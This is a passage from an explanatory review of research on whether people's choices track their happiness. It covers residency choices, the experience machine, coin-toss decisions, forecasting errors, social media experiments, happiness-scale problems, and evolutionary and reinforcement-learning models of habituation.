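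Residencies are hard work, so students might have been giving up happiness now for more of it later. The researchers also asked students how happy each programme would make them in the first ten years of their career, in the rest of it, and after retirement. They combined these answers with predicted happiness during the residency, using the weights that best matched the students' choices. The resulting trade-offs were still far from those implied by the choices, and further from them than the trade-offs based on the ladder question alone.

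Despite these differences, predicted well-being was a fairly good guide to which of two programmes a student preferred. When the two had different ladder ratings, the student preferred the higher-rated one 80% of the time. The figure was 77% for life satisfaction and 71% for happiness. A programme that is better in nearly every way will rank higher whatever weights the student uses. The weights matter when the student has to trade one thing for another, such as prestige for social life. Consistent with this, the ladder ratings agreed with the choice in 90% of comparisons between a student's first and fourth programmes, but in only 78% between the first and second.

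Only about 18% of invited students took part, so those who did may not be typical. They also rated the programmes after ranking them, and this may have led them to rate their favourites more highly on everything. That would make choice and predicted happiness look more alike than they are, so it can't explain the differences in the table.

### When choosing brings guilt or pride

An option can also bring more or less happiness depending on who picks it. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, give the example of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would feel guilty about keeping it all, so she splits it equally, but she would prefer that someone else step in and give her everything. Letting her hand over the decision doesn't help, because she would feel just as guilty about handing it over.

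We can write Norma's utility as U(X,x), where X is the set of options and x is the one she picks. Adding any amount W(X) that depends only on the set changes the utility of every option in it equally, so she makes the same choices. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she would rather face one set of options or another, including a set in which somebody has already decided for her.

Bernheim and colleagues' solution is to use people's choices to find out how much different feelings matter to them. In an online experiment, participants chose between more and less equal ways of dividing a few dollars with a partner, such as $2 each or $4 and nothing. They also saw divisions that a computer had picked. Each time, they rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, happiness, overall satisfaction, and sense of fairness and unfairness. The researchers estimated the weight of each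 feeling from the choices participants made themselves, applied those weights to the feelings participants reported when the computer decided, and converted the totals into dollars.

By this measure, a less equal division was worth $1.03 more to people on average when the computer picked it than when they did. A more equal division was worth $0.37 more. People's own choices therefore exaggerated their preference for the fairer outcome by about $0.80. Most participants rated their feelings after choosing and might have adjusted the ratings to justify their choices, but the results were similar for a smaller group who gave their ratings first.

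Even here, people's choices depended on more than happiness. When all other ratings were equal, including happiness and satisfaction, people were about 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option if it had the highest guilt rating rather than the lowest.

The same problem affects larger decisions. In a 2025 survey, Bernheim and colleagues asked Americans about raising the penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early from 10% to 30%, to help people resist temptation. While 44.0% thought the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, only 19.3% thought so if the government imposed it. These answers were again hypothetical, but they suggest that people signing up for a restriction is poor evidence that they would be happy to have it forced on them.

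This method can include guilt, pride and much else, but it assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contentious and refer to a well-known thought experiment against it.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone who plugged in would believe they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people say they would not plug in. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the argument philosophers have built on this: the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. If that is right, people want more than happy experiences.

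*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists several other possible explanations that critics have suggested, including that people doubt the machine would work, can't put their loved ones out of their minds, or find the whole idea horrifying. They may also have a status quo bias, an undue preference for keeping things as they are. According to the EA Forum's *Reversal test*, Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene independently thought of checking for this bias by asking people whether they would leave the machine if they were already in it.

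In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe de Brigard asked students whether they would stay connected if they learned that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine. Of those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% would stay connected. So would 46% of those told nothing about their real life, and 50% of those told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they know, whether or not it is real, and that their refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine is not evidence that they value reality.

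Each group had only 24 students, and their reluctance isn't necessarily a bias. They may have wanted to keep their friends and home. But a person who won't exchange their friends for equally pleasant strangers also seems to care about something besides pleasant experiences.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the distortions one at a time. Cutting irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to decide for a stranger instead of themselves added 12 points. Saying that the stranger had already spent about half their life in the machine, so that neither choice preserved the status quo, added another 12 points. Together, these changes turned a large majority against the machine into a roughly even split. Status quo bias therefore explains part of the usual answer,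 but removing it accounted for less than a third of the total change. Nozick's case is no longer good evidence that nearly everyone values reality for its own sake, though many people still chose reality.

### Separate aims or a broader happiness

Economists who use happiness surveys in place of data on choices often assume that people would choose whatever made them happiest if they could forecast it correctly. The surveys of students and patients instead support Kimball and Willis's view that people knowingly give up happiness for other things. This evidence applies only to happiness as the survey questions measured it. Someone who takes a dull job to pay for a child's education might say that they could not have had a happy life without doing so. If happiness includes purpose and family, that person has not given up any happiness.

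Some results support this broader view. Answers about satisfaction with life as a whole matched people's choices better than answers about feelings did. In Denver, 11% of answers about life satisfaction conflicted with people's choices, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness. The students also gave their own happiness less weight when it was one item in a list of 12 than when they rated it alone. They may have understood "your own happiness" more narrowly because the list had separate items for their family's happiness and their sense of purpose. In the residency study, Benjamin and colleagues admit that the distinction between measures of well-being and features of a programme is partly arbitrary.

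Adding purpose to happiness would not have explained the medical students' residency choices, because a sense that life was worthwhile already counted for more in their predicted happiness than in their choices. The factors missing from their predictions were mainly prestige, career prospects and their partner's wishes. A happy partner would presumably make a student happier too, but students could already have included that in their predictions, and their partner's wishes still carried extra weight in their choices.

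When the researchers calculated a weighted total from the answers to all their questions about well-being and the nine features of the programmes, it was higher for the preferred programme in 82% of comparisons. However, they had set the weights to match the students' choices. If we defined happiness broadly enough to mean this total, people would choose what they expect to make them happier almost by definition.

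## Whether what people choose does make them happier

In the surveys of patients and students, people said about 83% of the time that they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. It is harder to find out whether they were right, because researchers can ask people how happy they are with what they chose, but not how happy they would have been with the alternative.

### People leave what dissatisfies them

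Surveys that follow the same people for years show that choices and happiness are at least connected. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations from Germany, the UK and Australia, in which people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health each year. In all three countries, those who gave lower ratings were more likely to move house, separate, change jobs or go to hospital the following year. The pattern was similar when Kaiser and Oswald compared people only with themselves in other years and adjusted for changes in income and family. In most cases, each step down the scale raised the chance of leaving by roughly the same amount.

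In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score also predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables, including income, education, employment and number of children. The margins were often tiny. For moving house in Germany, the model with the satisfaction score explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other variables explained 8.9%. The largest relative difference was for job changes in the UK, at 4.4% against 2.0%. The three exceptions were moving house in Australia and hospital visits in Australia and the UK, though people often have little choice about going to hospital.

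We would expect these results if people try to get away from what makes them unhappy. But Kaiser and Oswald did not look at how satisfied people were after leaving, and someone who quits a dull job may find another just as dull. Even if satisfaction rose, leaving might not be the cause, because people tend to leave after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

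Whether a choice makes people happier has to be tested directly, as research on moving house shows. In 2011, Satoshi Nakazato, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi reported that Germans who had moved to improve their living conditions became more satisfied with their housing and largely stayed that way, but their satisfaction with life as a whole hardly changed. The couple who bought the bigger house might likewise love it but not become happier, even though they expected both.

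### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) used coin tosses to compare people who made a change with similar people who did not. A website invited anyone struggling with a decision to let a virtual coin make it for them. In about a year, the site collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

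Chance determined what the coin told people to do, so the two groups should have been alike beforehand. For important decisions, those whom the coin told to make a change were 11.2 percentage points more likely to report having made one by the six-month survey. They were also about 0.24 points happier on average, on a scale that seems to have had ten points. If the coin affected happiness only by causing changes, those extra changes must account for the whole difference. The effect of each one is then:

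0.24 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points

This effect is large but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. After two months the estimate was only 0.55 and not statistically significant. For less important decisions, such as whether to go on a diet or get a tattoo, it was close to zero both times. The estimate for quitting a job was 5.2 points after six months, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale. The evidence that changes helped is therefore better than the evidence about how much they helped.

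The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited most of them through media connected with the book *Freakonomics*, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All of them were willing to toss a coin over a decision they found difficult. The result applies only to people whose decision the coin toss could change, so it isn't evidence that happily married people should divorce.

Many participants also dropped out. The six-month results for important decisions cover 2,874 of roughly 8,000 tosses, partly because the study ended before some people were due a second survey. Levitt checked for bias using reports from friends and relatives some participants had nominated. According to these reports, people who followed the coin were 7 percentage points more likely to answer the six-month survey, so the coin probably changed fewer decisions than it seemed to.

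It would be a bigger problem if happy people were especially likely to answer when the coin toss had come out in favour of change, and unhappy people when it had come out against. Levitt found no sign of this, but his check used fewer than 500 people and could have missed a moderate bias.

If these people had cared only about happiness and predicted it correctly, the undecided should have ended up about equally happy either way. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. Some might instead have knowingly given up happiness for other reasons, such as keeping a family together. But two months later, those who had made a change because of the coin were also considerably more likely to think they had decided correctly, which suggests that at least some of the caution was a mistake.

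### How well people predict their feelings

People might avoid changes because they overestimate how bad the consequences would feel. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call the general tendency to overestimate the emotional effect of events the impact bias. In a study they ran with colleagues, college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness. The fans expected to think about the game more than they did, and their predictions improved when they first considered what else would be on their minds. Gilbert and Wilson also think people underestimate how well they will cope with bad events.

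*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) combined 84 such studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated the strength of their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations. But Levine and colleagues think much of the overestimate comes from people misunderstanding the question. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and predict how happy they will feel in general. People often think the question is about how they will feel about the election. Later, the researchers ask how happy they are without mentioning the election, so the two answers are about different things.

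The size of the error depended on what researchers asked and when. When they asked about general feelings some time after the event, the overestimate was 0.80 standard deviations. When they asked about feelings towards the event itself, or asked straight after it, the average errors were not statistically different from zero. One of these averages was 0.37 standard deviations but came from few studies, so people may have made real errors there too. Wilson and Gilbert rejected the criticism in a 2013 reply, *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*.

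A German survey avoids the misunderstanding because its questions don't mention any event. Each year, it asked people how satisfied they were with life and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compared what people predicted in their first interview after a major event with how satisfied they were five years later. The table shows how far each figure was below the person's usual level before the event, on a scale from 0 to 10.

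| Event | Fall in the first year | Fall expected in five years | Actual fall after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a spouse | 1.24 | 0.62 | None |
| Becoming unemployed | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Losing a job when a workplace closed | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Becoming disabled | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

These figures are evidence of adaptation, the tendency for an event's effect on happiness to fade. Widowed people were back to their usual satisfaction after three to four years, while people who had lost a job or become disabled recovered only partly. In every row, people expected to recover, but by less than they did. Widowed people expected to regain 0.62 points and regained about 1.26, so they failed to foresee about half of their recovery. People failed to foresee 33% of their recovery from unemployment and 56% of their recovery from disability, although the error for disability was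 only marginally significant.

Newly married people made the opposite mistake and were too optimistic. Odermatt and Stutzer found no consistent error in either direction among people who had separated or divorced.

People who stayed widowed made errors of a similar size, which suggests that widowed people underestimated their ability to adapt, not just their chances of meeting someone new. But the survey asked for both ratings in the same interview, so people may have based their prediction on how they felt that day. A newly widowed person might also be uncomfortable telling an interviewer that they expect to be happy again.

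People made these predictions after the event, so the results don't show that the predictions led anyone to choose badly. The error would matter for choices if people also made it beforehand. For example, someone might stay in a job they dislike because they overestimate how long unemployment would make them miserable.

Predictions about ordinary days are more accurate. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 Australian adults each evening how they would feel the next day, then asked how they felt up to nine times during that day. On a scale from 0 to 100, people overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. Their predictions for a whole week were less accurate. They overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points compared with the ratings they gave during the week, and by 8 compared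 with how they remembered it.

To choose well between two options, a person often needs only to know which will feel better. Moeck and colleagues' participants could do this to some extent, since they tended to feel better than usual on days when they had expected to. But when a person's prediction was 10 points above their average prediction, their positive feelings were only about 3 points above their usual level. In a second study, 69 students and alumni of an American university predicted how they would feel about the event they were least looking forward to that day. They again had a fair idea of which events would be worse, and slightly overestimated how bad they would feel.

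An overestimate can still lead to a bad choice when the person has to give something up. Someone who expects a promotion to add 2 points to their happiness, when it will add half a point, is right to want it but may be wrong to work an extra ten hours a week for it.

Errors also cause bad choices when they depend on the person's mood or appetite at the time. Kahneman and Thaler give this as one reason why people don't maximise their experience of outcomes. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Among those who would receive it in the late afternoon, when people are usually hungry, 78% chose an unhealthy snack if asked at that time of day and 56% if asked just after lunch. Present bias doesn't explain this, because nobody would get the snack for a week. The hungry workers may have been better at imagining what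 they would want, but the two groups can't both have been right on average.

### Commuting and cigarettes

People should accept a long commute only if it brings something in return, such as higher pay or a nicer home. But in *Stress That Doesn't Pay* (2008), Alois Stutzer and Bruno Frey found that Germans with longer commutes were less satisfied with life, even though their satisfaction should already have reflected any benefits of the job or the home. By one of their early estimates, someone who travelled an hour each way would have needed about 40% more pay to be as satisfied as someone with no commute.

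That percentage is large partly because pay has only a small effect on reported satisfaction, so offsetting even a modest loss takes a lot of money. People may underestimate how unpleasant a daily commute will be, as Stutzer and Frey suggest, but they may also accept it for the sake of a partner's job or a child's school. However, Ben Clark and colleagues reported in 2020 that workers in England whose commutes grew longer became less satisfied with their jobs and their free time, but not with their lives overall.

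Cigarette taxes offer another test. Taxing a product normally makes its buyers worse off, but smokers who keep planning to quit tomorrow might welcome a tax that pushes them to do it. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005), Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan compared places and years with different cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada. Because a tax changes who actually smokes, they studied people whose characteristics made them likely to smoke. These people reported being happier when taxes were higher.

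But places that raise cigarette taxes may also be changing in other ways, and the result has not held everywhere. In 2015, Odermatt and Stutzer studied 40 European countries and regions and found that higher cigarette prices made likely smokers less satisfied with life. Smoking bans made smokers who wanted to quit more satisfied. Some smokers probably buy cigarettes against their own interests, but the evidence on prices is too mixed to show that most smokers would be happier if they paid more. Levitt's coin-toss study is too imprecise to help here, because the estimated effect of trying to quit on happiness after six months was −1.1 points with a standard error of 2.0.

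### Paying people to leave social media

The social media experiments provide better evidence because they assigned people at random. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some American Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Typical users had asked for about $100 to do this, which suggests that Facebook was worth a good deal to them. Yet those who left reported slightly higher subjective well-being than those who stayed, by 0.09 standard deviations. They also had about an hour more free time a day, and several weeks after the experiment they still used Facebook over 20% less than the others.

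Much larger experiments before the 2020 presidential election produced smaller effects. Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that deactivating Facebook for six weeks improved a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations among nearly 20,000 users. Deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041 among more than 15,000. The comparison groups deactivated their accounts for only the first week. If happiness ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, an effect of 0.060 would be 0.12 points.

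Effects this small are easy to miss. Also in 2025, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined the results of several experiments in which people gave up social media. Most of these experiments were far smaller than Allcott's. They found no significant average effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

The participants in all these experiments knew whether they had left, so those who left may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The two largest experiments also took place just before elections, when social media may be especially unpleasant. Even if the effect is real, people who use Facebook are not necessarily making a mistake, because those who left in 2018 knew less about the news, and people may accept slightly worse moods in return for being informed.

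People may also use social media because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to quit TikTok or Instagram on their own, and how they would feel about everyone at their college quitting together. On average, the students wanted to be paid to quit on their own, but would have paid to have everyone quit. Staying could therefore be the best choice for each student, while leaving them all worse off than if the platform did not exist.

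### Whether happiness scores can be compared

All of these findings depend on what people mean when they rate their happiness with a number. When one person's rating rises from 4 to 5 and another's from 8 to 9, nobody knows whether their happiness has risen by the same amount. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that this undermines most comparisons of average happiness.

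Suppose everyone in one town says they are "fairly happy", while in another town half the people say they are "very happy" and half say they are "not happy". If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, both towns average 1. But if the step from fairly to very happy is twice as large as the step below it, the scores should be 0, 1 and 3, and the second town has the higher average, 1.5 to 1. If that step is only half as large as the one below it, the scores should be 0, 2 and 3, and the first town has the higher average, 2 to 1.5. We can't tell from the answers which scores are right.

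The problem can remain even when one group gives higher answers throughout, because people who tick the same box may differ in how happy they are. Bond and Lang showed that spacing the scale differently, while keeping everyone's answers in the same order, could reverse nine well-known findings from happiness research.

One reply is that such a reversal may require an implausible scale. Kaiser and Oswald's results give this some support, because each step on the scale changed the chance of leaving by a similar amount. If a step from 8 to 9 were ten times as large as one from 4 to 5, we might expect it to affect what people did much more. However, this assumes that the chance of leaving rises steadily with unhappiness, which nobody has measured independently.

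Other researchers have looked for methods that need weaker assumptions. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues proposed comparing medians instead of averages, since stretching a scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used the time people took to answer. They reasoned that someone who is clearly very happy will choose the top answer faster than someone who only just belongs there, so response times can show differences between people who give the same answer. Their data conflicted with the usual statistical assumptions in some cases, but broadly supported the conclusions researchers draw using those assumptions.

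People may also use the same scale differently. Two people with identical lives might rate their happiness at 6 and 8 because one avoids high numbers. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured this by asking about 3,350 people to rate things that had the same objective answer for everyone. Their ratings differed substantially, and the differences were related to characteristics that happiness researchers often compare, such as age or sex. Adjusting for these differences in scale use changed some standard results.

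Neither problem weakens the link between low satisfaction and leaving much. The link holds when people are compared only with themselves, and a score can predict what someone will do even if its steps are unequal. In the coin-toss and social media experiments, random assignment should have made the groups similar in how they used the scale. The averages could still mislead if, for example, leaving Facebook helped some people and harmed others. Levitt's participants also said directly whether they were better or worse off than six months earlier, and those who had made a change because of the coin gave more positive answers.

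The estimates of adaptation are less reliable, because they assume both that the steps on the scale are equal and that people use the scale the same way before and after the event. Someone whose spouse has died might call an ordinary week an 8 when they would once have called it a 7. Part of their apparent recovery would then be a change in how they use the scale, and their predictions of how they would feel might have been more accurate than they appear. The estimate of a 40% pay rise for commuters is less reliable still, because it depends on the relative sizes of two effects on the scale and on who chooses to commute.

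## Why wanting and happiness would be linked only loosely

If happiness evolved because it guides behaviour, people should mostly want things that make them happier. This doesn't explain as easily why good fortune stops feeling good, or why people overestimate how much a change will affect them. Some economists think both result from limits on how much a feeling can signal. Researchers who study learning and the brain have found other reasons why people might want something more or less than they enjoy it.

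### A feeling with a moving standard

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as an instrument for comparing options. Their example is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. Natural selection could not settle in advance which tree to climb on a given day, but it could favour people who felt good when they found a lot of fruit. The gatherer then does whatever promises the most happiness. The model puts two limits on this feeling:

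- Happiness has a lowest and a highest possible level, which we can call 0 and 1.
- People can't tell two options apart when the expected happiness from each is too similar.

Suppose one route yields 10 kilos of fruit a day on average and another yields 9, and a gatherer can't notice a difference in expected happiness smaller than 0.05. If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 kilos, expected happiness would be 0.10 for the first route and 0.09 for the second, and the gatherer couldn't tell which was better.

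Rayo and Becker prove that the most informative feeling is all or nothing. Happiness is 1 if the haul reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and the best threshold is very close to what the best choice yields on average. Suppose luck makes each route's haul vary around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kilos. With a threshold of 10 kilos, the better route succeeds on 50% of days and the worse one on 31%. Expected happiness is now 0.50 for the better route and 0.31 for the worse one, a difference that is easy to notice.

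Then the trees become more productive, and the routes yield 60 and 59 kilos. If the threshold stayed at 10, the gatherer would be happy every day on either route and have no reason to prefer the better one. Once the threshold rises to 60, the chance of a happy day is again 0.50 on the better route and 0.31 on the other. The gatherer is delighted at first, but habituates and ends up happy on half of all days, as before, with six times as much fruit.

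Moving the threshold is useful only if past results help predict what is possible now. In the simplest version with several periods, good and bad luck persist, so the best threshold is the previous period's haul. If neighbours have the same good and bad seasons as the person, their hauls also help separate good choices from luck. The threshold then becomes the person's own previous haul plus any increase in the neighbours' average. A neighbour who has just become richer therefore makes the person less happy, but one who has always been richer does not.

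People feel more than just bliss or misery, and Rayo and Becker get a smooth curve by assuming that extreme feelings strain the body. Their account also requires that people still have the feelings that suited their ancestors, and that they don't make less effort today to lower tomorrow's standard. This could be because they don't know they will adapt, or because the standard depends on what they could have achieved rather than on what they did.

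### Why wrong predictions might be useful

Robson and Samuelson (2010), in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, keep the same two limits but add a second choice, made after the results of the first. For example, a person picks a valley to live in and then decides how to hunt there. They assume that people face too many new situations for natural selection to attach feelings to particular actions, so selection can attach them only to results that matter for survival and reproduction.

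Suppose the good valley provides 20 units of food on average and the poor one 16, each with a standard deviation of 4. When the person is choosing a valley, the best threshold for happiness is 20. They have a 50% chance of reaching it in the good valley but only 16% in the poor one, so they expect to be much happier in the good valley. Once they settle in the poor valley, a threshold of 20 is no longer the best guide to hunting there, so it falls to 16, the average they can now expect. They are then happy half the time, as they would be in the good valley.

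Someone who foresaw this adjustment and cared only about their future happiness would have no reason to choose the good valley. In the model, people who fail to foresee it leave more descendants. Natural selection can therefore favour a decision utility that differs from the happiness a choice brings.

People can overestimate or underestimate how happy an outcome will make them. Someone who imagines getting 24 units in the good valley expects a happiness of 1. But some of the extra food would probably come from a lucky start, which is already built into the later threshold, so on average they will be less happy than they expect. Someone who imagines getting 16 units expects a happiness of 0 but will, on average, be happier than that. Higher totals still bring more happiness on average, so wanting and happiness remain linked, but more weakly. People in the German survey also erred in both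 directions, with the newly widowed too pessimistic and the newly married too optimistic.

Robson and Samuelson point out that choices in their model satisfy the axioms of revealed preference as long as people can detect fairly small differences. So a person could have a perfect consistency score and still be wrong about how most outcomes will feel. But the model can't explain why people knowingly give up happiness, because it assumes people choose whatever they predict will feel best. It might fit the couple with the bigger house, but not the medical students, whose choices gave prestige more weight than their predictions of happiness did.

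### Happiness and surprise

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward someone receives and the reward they predicted. It is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. Many learning algorithms use these errors to correct their predictions, and dopamine neurons in the midbrain seem to signal something similar. If a light always comes before a squirt of juice, an animal's dopamine neurons gradually stop responding to the juice and start responding to the light.

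Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested whether such errors affect happiness. In a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted this equation to each person's ratings, with each sum running over all the choices so far:

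Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Here CR_j is the certain amount if the person took it on choice j. If they gambled, EV_j is the gamble's average payoff and RPE_j is the prediction error, the actual payoff minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how much each affects happiness, and w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ makes older events count for less. γ averaged 0.61, so a win five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of one just now.

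All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected payoffs. We can rearrange the equation to see what this implies for a gamble that pays R:

w₂ EV + w₃ (R − EV) = w₃ R − (w₃ − w₂) EV

A given prize therefore brings more happiness when the person expected less. But looking forward to a good gamble also increases happiness, and a person with low expectations misses some of that.

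On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. Earnings rose during the experiment, but happiness did not. The same pattern of weights appeared among 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. When Rutledge and colleagues used the weights from the scanner experiment to predict ratings in other experiments, the equation typically explained a little over 23% of the variation. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) repeated the study using a preregistered plan in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*. They confirmed most of the results, according to FORRT, which keeps a record of replications.

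A later study, *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. People's happiness depended on how surprising it was to win or lose, which helped them learn the probabilities. Reward prediction errors, which also reflect the size of the reward, affected people's choices in the same task but not their happiness.

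The equation doesn't explain how people could get fully used to a better life. If every gamble became £1 better and people learned to expect this, prediction errors would average zero again, but expected payoffs would stay higher, and so would happiness. For happiness to return to its old level, the baseline would also have to fall, or people would have to start measuring payoffs from a higher point. The experiments also involved small sums over minutes, so they provide little evidence about satisfaction with a career or a marriage.

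### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull that a reward or a sign of it has on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Rats can't rate their happiness, but they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves but still reacted normally when sugar was put in their mouths. In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues found that mice with unusually high dopamine levels pursued sweet food more eagerly but didn't show more pleasure when they tasted it. Liking seems to depend more on small areas where opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, increase the facial signs of pleasure.

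Wanting can even change before an animal has any new experience of pleasure. Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it, although they had never enjoyed the salt. A standard learning algorithm that has stored one low value for the lever can't do this without retraining. *Reward Bases* simulates the experiment with an agent that stores separate values for salt and juice and can reweight them as the state of its body changes.

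In 1993, Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed that addiction is an extreme case of this separation. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to the drug and anything associated with it. Someone may then want the drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less. In a 2006 study of Parkinson's patients, Andrew Evans and colleagues found that those who compulsively took their dopamine medication released more dopamine in response to it. The amount released was related to how much they wanted the drug, but not to how much they liked it.

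Other researchers put more weight on relief. In George Koob's account, repeated drug use leaves people feeling worse without the drug, so they take it to escape that feeling. On this view, an addicted person may still be choosing what makes them feel better at that moment, although the habit makes them less happy overall. Both processes may contribute to addiction.

The separation is only partial, since dopamine also seems to affect how people feel. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes a later study by Rutledge and colleagues in which a drug that raised dopamine levels increased the effect of prediction errors on happiness. Rats' reactions to sugar are also very different from a student's choice of hospital. The rat experiments are good evidence that wanting can continue without pleasure, but they don't show how often this explains ordinary choices.

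### Simulated dissatisfaction

Computer simulations can test whether habituation and comparison would help an agent to learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, placed simple learning agents in a grid of squares where one square contained food. The agents' score was the reward they collected, mainly one point for each step spent on the food. But they learned from a different signal:

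f = w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q) + w₃ (r − ρ)

Here r is the actual reward and Q is the agent's current estimate of how good the action is. The second term produces habituation because Q rises as the agent gets used to a reward. The third compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level ρ. Dubey and colleagues treat f as the agent's happiness.

In a small grid, the best agent that learned only from comparing rewards with an aspiration level scored 2,097 on average over 2,500 steps, while the best agent that learned only from the actual reward scored 1,322. With an aspiration level of 0.9, every empty square counts as −0.9, so the agent soon prefers squares it hasn't tried. An agent without aspirations has no reason to prefer unexplored squares until it happens to find the food.

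Habituation helped when the food moved to a new corner every 1,250 steps. An agent that used both habituation and comparison scored 2,846, compared with 840 for an ordinary agent that learned only from the actual reward. In a simpler world with four squares, the ordinary agent's estimate of the food square's value climbed towards 100, while the estimate of the agent that used both settled near 1. When the food disappeared, the ordinary agent kept waiting where the food had been, while the agent that used both soon moved on.

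The agents with the highest scores tended to be moderately unhappy by this measure. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be content on any empty square and might never find the food. But when agents had to choose between ten options with very similar payoffs, comparison lowered their happiness without improving their score.

Dubey and colleagues searched 1,330 versions of f for the best one, and the actual reward is a special case of the formula, so it isn't surprising that some version did better than the actual reward. The size of the gains and the reasons for them are more informative. Other methods can also encourage exploration. In a task with ten fixed options, an algorithm that deliberately tried uncertain options scored 4,876, compared with 4,796 for an agent whose aspirations rose over time. However, agents with aspirations did better than this algorithm after the payoffs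 suddenly changed.

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) added a "pain" signal, which an agent infers from how often its happiness has been negative. In one comparison in a changing world, the best agents with a persistent, chronic form of the signal scored 4,215 on average, compared with 3,814 for the best agents with a normal form. The chronic agent's total well-being stayed negative throughout its life, and its momentary well-being rose to about zero only when it reached the food. But among all the agents tested in that comparison, those with the chronic signal performed worst overall.

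In these simulations, each agent still pursues what the researchers call its happiness. That happiness differs from the score, much as natural selection might favour people who survive and reproduce rather than people who are content. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations don't separate wanting from liking.

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes an agent that chooses its own goals by how much positive surprise it expects from them. The expected surprise is the true value of pursuing a goal minus the agent's current estimate of that value. Once the estimate is accurate, the difference is zero, and the agent looks for another goal even if the old one is still rewarding. Gershman suggests that this could explain why people adapt to good things, and why they often prefer rising pay even when the total is lower.

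### Telling the explanations apart

Psychologists knew about habituation and comparison before anyone built these models, so the models' ability to reproduce these effects is weak evidence for any one explanation. The evolutionary models' assumptions do have some independent support. Robson and Samuelson cite experiments in which stronger electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres increased the response only up to a limit, and others in which monkeys' neurons responded to how good a reward was relative to the alternatives.

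But the models can also fit many patterns after the fact. In the version that Rayo and Becker apply to happiness surveys, people adapt fully to a lasting change in income if the weights on their past income add up to 1, and only partly if the weights add up to less. A similar rule for other events could describe both widowed people's full recovery and unemployed people's partial one. To predict the difference, researchers would have to measure the weights independently.

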